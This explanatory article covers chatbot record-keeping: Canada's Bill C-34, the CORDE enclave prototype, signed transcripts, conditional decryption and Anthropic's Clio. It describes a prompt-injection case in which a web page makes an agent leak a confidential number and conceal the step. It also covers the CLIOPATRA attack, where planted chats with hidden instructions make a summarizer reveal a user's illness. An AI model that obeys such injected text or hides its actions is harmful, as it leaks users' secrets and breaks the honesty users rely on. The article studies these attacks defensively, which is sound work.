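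Section 25 is vaguer and could affect more conversations. It requires companies to keep "all records" necessary to determine whether they are complying with the law. A regulator might argue that it needs some transcripts to tell whether a chatbot interrupted a suicidal user. A company could answer that test results and a log of interruptions are enough, and keeping only those would be much better for privacy. The bill sets no retention period for these records and leaves the details to regulations.

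Much else in the bill depends on regulations too. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticizes the government for leaving dozens of key issues for later. One member of parliament had defended this by suggesting that a bill covering everything would run to 1,500 pages. The issues left for later include whether companies must keep users' chatbot conversations at all.

Under Bill C-34, the commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose larger fines for some offenses, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). These penalties might lead a company that is unsure what Section 25 requires to keep more records than it needs. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional implications, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure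 among the rights that the bill may affect.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in June that the legislation couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, after the shooter's chats leaked, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. The Canadian Press noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or something new.

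Parliament hadn't passed the bill by early December. Miller appeared before the House of Commons heritage committee on December 1, and Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) reported that the government was willing to accept changes. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted amendments. If the bill passes, its main provisions will take effect only on a date set by the cabinet.

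## Investigating an incident without handing over the conversation

A law requiring chatbot companies to keep conversations would still have to specify who could read them. In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues described CORDE, a research prototype in which an AI model reads the saved conversation inside an enclave and reports why something went wrong, so nobody at the company has to see the text. Other approaches leave the transcript with the user, lock it until certain conditions are met, or look only for patterns across many conversations.

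### Confine or declare

Many tasks require some data to leave the enclave. An AI agent that books a trip has to send dates and names to an airline, and a provider may need to learn that its software has failed. Under CORDE's "confine or declare" rule, anything derived from a user's data stays in the enclave unless the software first records its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it. The user can read this record, called a declaration, and can detect any later change to it.

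The rule covers search queries and summaries as well as the user's own words. It doesn't cover the encrypted reply that goes back to the user, or a saved chat that only the enclave can decrypt.

The rule also doesn't limit what may leave, so a provider could send itself an entire transcript as long as it declared this first. Shiina and colleagues therefore see CORDE as a complement to systems that restrict the content, such as the fixed safety signals in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

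### A leaked secret and a cafe's opening hours

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with invented data and an openly available model, Qwen3-32B. The user gives the agent a confidential reference number and tells it not to send the number to external services, and the agent agrees. The user then asks it to look up a cafe's opening hours on a web page.

The page contains malicious instructions telling the agent to first "verify" the browser by opening a second web address with the reference number added to it, and then to answer the question without mentioning this step. The agent follows them. Its reply gives only the opening hours, so the user has no reason to suspect a leak.

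CORDE doesn't prevent this, and the number is already on a stranger's server. But the software declared both web requests before sending them, so the user can open the record and find the number in the second address. The user then sends the provider a short summary that identifies the conversation and that address, with the number removed.

The provider passes the summary to an investigating model inside the enclave and asks for a timeline of up to 150 words. The prompt doesn't mention a malicious page. The model loads the saved chat, which includes the tool calls and results that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have, and finds that the instruction came from the web page, not the user. Metadata alone couldn't show this in the earlier example of the leaked contract. The software declares the report before the provider receives it, and the user can check that the report doesn't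 contain the reference number.

The report was right about where the instruction came from, but it wasn't very good. It called the leak a "policy violation" and left out that the page had told the agent to hide what it did. An engineer would want to know that, because it explains why the user saw nothing wrong.

### How a user would notice a missing entry

In an ordinary audit trail, a hash chain can expose a changed entry but not an event that the software never recorded. CORDE therefore requires the software to submit the declaration to a ledger in a separate enclave before sending data. The software sends the data only if the ledger confirms that it has stored the declaration.

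This works only if the agent's code has no other way to let data out. Shiina and colleagues wrote a tool that searches the code for such routes, including writes to files and network connections. Checking the prototype took less than eight minutes. The tool does not check some trusted components, including the program that runs the language model, so somebody still has to review those.

The ledger numbers each user's declarations in order. Suppose a user asks for all of them and the ledger signs a statement that the latest is number 14. If number 9 is missing, the user's software reports an error. The provider also can't reuse an old statement from when there were only eight declarations, because each request contains a new random number that the ledger must include in its signed answer.

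A dishonest provider might keep two ledgers, one for the real disclosures and a cleaner one to show users. To prevent this, each ledger creates its own signing key inside its enclave. Before the user's device sends any data, it uses remote attestation to check which ledger the AI service is bound to. The device later checks the declarations against that ledger's key.

### What the tests measured

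Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of tests in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Tasks took an average of 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them. The server receiving the agent's requests independently counted 13,402, and each one matched a declaration. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the software held back the corresponding requests.

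In a separate test, the ledger handled about 880 declarations a second. Shiina and colleagues estimate that this would support roughly 7,300 AppWorld tasks at once, and a provider could add more ledgers.

The delay looks tiny partly because the agent was slow. Declarations added about 0.7 seconds to each task, and nearly all the remaining time was spent running the model. If a faster model made the same requests in 15 seconds, the declarations would add about 5%, which would probably still be acceptable. The agent completed only 96 of the 723 tasks, but it did equally badly without CORDE, so the declarations don't seem to have been the reason.

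These results are good evidence that a provider could record every disclosure at a reasonable cost, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the investigations would be accurate. None of the 723 tasks involved an investigation, and the cafe example is a single case in which a script generated the user's complaint. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to plant hundreds of failures with known causes and count how often the investigating model named the wrong cause or revealed a secret.

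The investigating model's findings may be inaccurate because it has to read the same malicious text that fooled the agent. In the demonstration, both models were Qwen3-32B. The researchers told the investigating model to treat saved messages as evidence and not as instructions, but they had given the agent a similar warning about web pages, and it obeyed the malicious page anyway. An attacker who knew about CORDE could add a second instruction telling any investigating model to blame the user.

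### What has to survive

CORDE needs a saved conversation, but WhatsApp's Incognito Chat erases its conversations, so an investigating model would have nothing to read. The ledger wouldn't contain the assistant's answer to the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin, because the answer went only to her and needed no declaration. At most, the ledger would contain a web search. If the enclave had saved the chat, she could open it herself. The investigating model would be more useful to the company, which could learn what its assistant got wrong without reading about her health.

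The ledger has to survive too, because it holds the declarations and the key to the saved chats. The prototype spreads it over three machines so it can survive losing one. If too many fail together, CORDE can't restore the old ledger, and users who ask for their declarations get an error that doesn't show whether the loss was an accident.

Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid any misconduct that users could detect, because it would damage their trust. That assumption is reasonable for everyday snooping but less so for a company facing a lawsuit over a death. Such a company might prefer one unexplained error to a record that could make it lose the case. A US federal court could impose its harshest penalties only if it found that the loss of the record was deliberate.

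The scheme also depends on the hardware being secure. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers broke into enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. An attacker with that kind of access might read saved conversations without producing any declaration.

Someone also has to look at the declarations. The AppWorld agent made about 18 requests per task, so a person who gave it ten tasks a day would collect around 185 declarations daily, and few people would read them all. Software could search them for passwords and account numbers, but it might miss a leak that rewords a secret, such as a search query that reveals an illness.

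### When the user is dead or is the wrongdoer

Under CORDE, a user's death wouldn't necessarily stop an investigation, because the key to the saved chats is in the ledger and not on the user's phone. The provider could look into a teenager's suicide without his passcode, for example. The investigating model can search all of a user's conversations, so nobody has to know beforehand which one matters.

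His parents would have less power. Only the user can read all the declarations about his data, so they would need his login. They would also depend on the provider to start the investigation and write the questions, so the company would be asking its own model whether its product had contributed to a death. A court could let the family's expert write the questions instead. But OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents have drawn opposite conclusions from the same full transcript. A model's 150-word summary would be unlikely to settle such a dispute, so someone would still have to read the conversation for a trial.

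A user who is planning a crime won't report himself. The provider could have a model inside the enclave look for threats and send a declared report to its staff, but the user could read the declaration and learn that the company had noticed him. Police often need to keep an inquiry secret from the suspect, and CORDE has no way to delay or hide an entry. Adding one would weaken the system for everybody else, because no user could then be sure their record was complete.

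Shiina and colleagues designed CORDE mainly for a living user who wants to know what happened to her data. The table compares it with the alternatives in the two harder cases.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | If the user has died | If the user is the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORDE | Research prototype | The provider can investigate, but relatives need the user's login to see the declarations | The provider can investigate, but the user can find out |
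| Transcript held by the user | In use; versions that prove the text is genuine are prototypes | Relatives need the user's device or key | The user can delete it or refuse to unlock it |
| Encrypted storage that opens on set conditions | An idea; some of the technology exists | The key holders can open it | The key holders can open it |
| Aggregate analysis | In use at Anthropic | Can't recover one person's chat | May expose a pattern across accounts |

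### Transcripts that users hold

Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, already gives users control of the keys and runs its model in an enclave. According to heise online's *Confer*, each user creates a passkey, which they can protect with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and their device uses it to derive further keys that Confer never sees. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* adds that people with the technical knowledge can check the code on the server.

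This gives the user a private transcript, but it doesn't prove to anyone else that the transcript is genuine. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT* that even a shared link to a chat is weak evidence, because the provider can change what the link displays. They write that the parties in lawsuits such as Raine and Garcia depend on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody altered the company's logs.

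One proposal is for the user's device and the provider's server to both sign the record. The software links each question and answer to the one before it with a hash, then combines the hashes of all the user's conversations into a single value for the account. The device and the server sign that value after each change. If the user later altered an answer, it would no longer match what the provider had signed. The provider's signature would also make it hard for the provider to plausibly deny a genuine answer.

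Ordinary chats complicate this because people regenerate replies, edit earlier questions and use several devices. VCT treats an edited question as a new branch and keeps the old one. It replaces a deleted conversation with a marker, so an investigator could learn that the conversation had existed but not what was in it. In the VCT prototype, signatures and other security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

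A user can also share a signed excerpt without revealing the rest. The signatures would prove that the excerpt was genuine but not that it was representative. Even with VCT, OpenAI could still argue, as it has, that the Raines quoted their son's chats selectively.

A signed transcript would be close to ideal for the woman on warfarin. She could show the answer about ibuprofen to her doctor, a lawyer or the company, and keep everything else private. The transcript would help her family much less if she died and they couldn't unlock her phone. The system is weakest against a user who wants to hide what he asked, since he can delete the text or refuse to unlock it.

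### Encrypted records that open on conditions

Someone other than the user has to be able to open the record, because the user may be dead or uncooperative. A provider could encrypt conversations and let others open them only on conditions set in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check on AI agents' actions. Software would compare each action with legal terms written beforehand, and for some military actions it could require approval from both a commander and a legal officer. The same kind of check could control who opens a stored conversation. The framework is still a proposal, and the paper lists a formal specification, a threat model and tests with real data among the remaining work.

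One way to enforce the conditions is to split the decryption key. A court, a regulator and the provider might each hold a share, and any two shares together could open a conversation. No single holder could then read it secretly, and an investigation could go ahead even if one refused.

*EigenAI* (2026) uses split keys for a different purpose, to check that a model produced the stated answer. Its software encrypts users' requests and combines the key shares only inside an enclave, which can rerun a request to make that check. The system also retires keys regularly and prevents old ones from being reconstructed. This improves security, but like a retention period, it would limit how long investigators could read a conversation. A family that came forward after the key was retired might find that nobody could decrypt the conversation.

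*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident agent log that can reveal selected entries while keeping the others private. An operator can also erase entries by destroying their keys. The researchers tested the log on simulated failures and questions they wrote themselves, so the results don't show how well it would serve an outside investigator after a real accident.

Of all these arrangements, conditional access would help most in a case like Tumbler Ridge, but it would also put everyone else's privacy at the most risk. Millions of people who had harmed nobody would have their conversations stored in a form that others could open. The conditions for access could at first cover only deaths and later expand to fraud or immigration offenses, without any change to the technology. A chatbot's record may also cover years of someone's private worries, whereas the cockpit recorders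 that investigators open after a plane crash usually capture a couple of hours of professionals at work.

A narrower version seems easier to defend. The system could keep conversations for 90 days, let users turn storage off, and require a judge's order to open one person's chats. Wrongdoers would turn storage off, but the bereaved families would have a better chance of getting the records than with a temporary chat, which is kept for 30 days. The provider couldn't read the conversations in the meantime.

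### Patterns across many conversations

Anthropic has used aggregate analysis since at least 2024. Its tool, first called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights, describes how people use Claude without showing researchers the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which one model summarizes each chat and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

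In a test, Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial chats into the right broad categories. It can also reveal misuse that no single conversation would. Anthropic used it to find a coordinated spam operation in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic.

Clio's privacy rules are looser for safety investigations than for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says employees who use the tool for research can't see raw conversations through it. But when the safety team uses it, Clio skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and its results can lead back to individual accounts. A small number of authorized staff may then read flagged conversations. Clio can help reviewers decide where to look, but it doesn't replace human review of suspected misuse.

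Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single rare event, however serious. A lone conversation in which Claude encouraged a suicide would probably be hidden in a broad group or fall below the minimum group size.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams received only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a result. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected its wording had produced misleading groups.

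Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. In a safety investigation, a regulator who asked "What was harmful about this medical advice?" could get alarming but largely meaningless figures.

The descriptions might also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. Their method exploits the minimum group size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the target's, so the group reaches the minimum only if the target's chat joins it. Hidden instructions in the planted chats then tell the summarizing model to reveal the target's illness. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers recovered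 the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats.

Those chats were artificial, and the figure isn't an estimate of the risk on Anthropic's live service. Anthropic considers the attack impractical there, because the attacker wouldn't know when a study was collecting chats and the planted ones would have to survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues argue that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn enough about a study to try the attack. Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But the team worked from material Anthropic had already produced, so it didn't test what an attacker could do by planting chats beforehand.

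Clio works on conversations that Anthropic stores, but a company could run something similar inside an enclave before the text disappeared. If 300 people had asked Incognito Chat about warfarin and ibuprofen, Meta might learn that the assistant often got the answer wrong, and could correct the problem. The woman in the hospital would still have no record of what the assistant told her.
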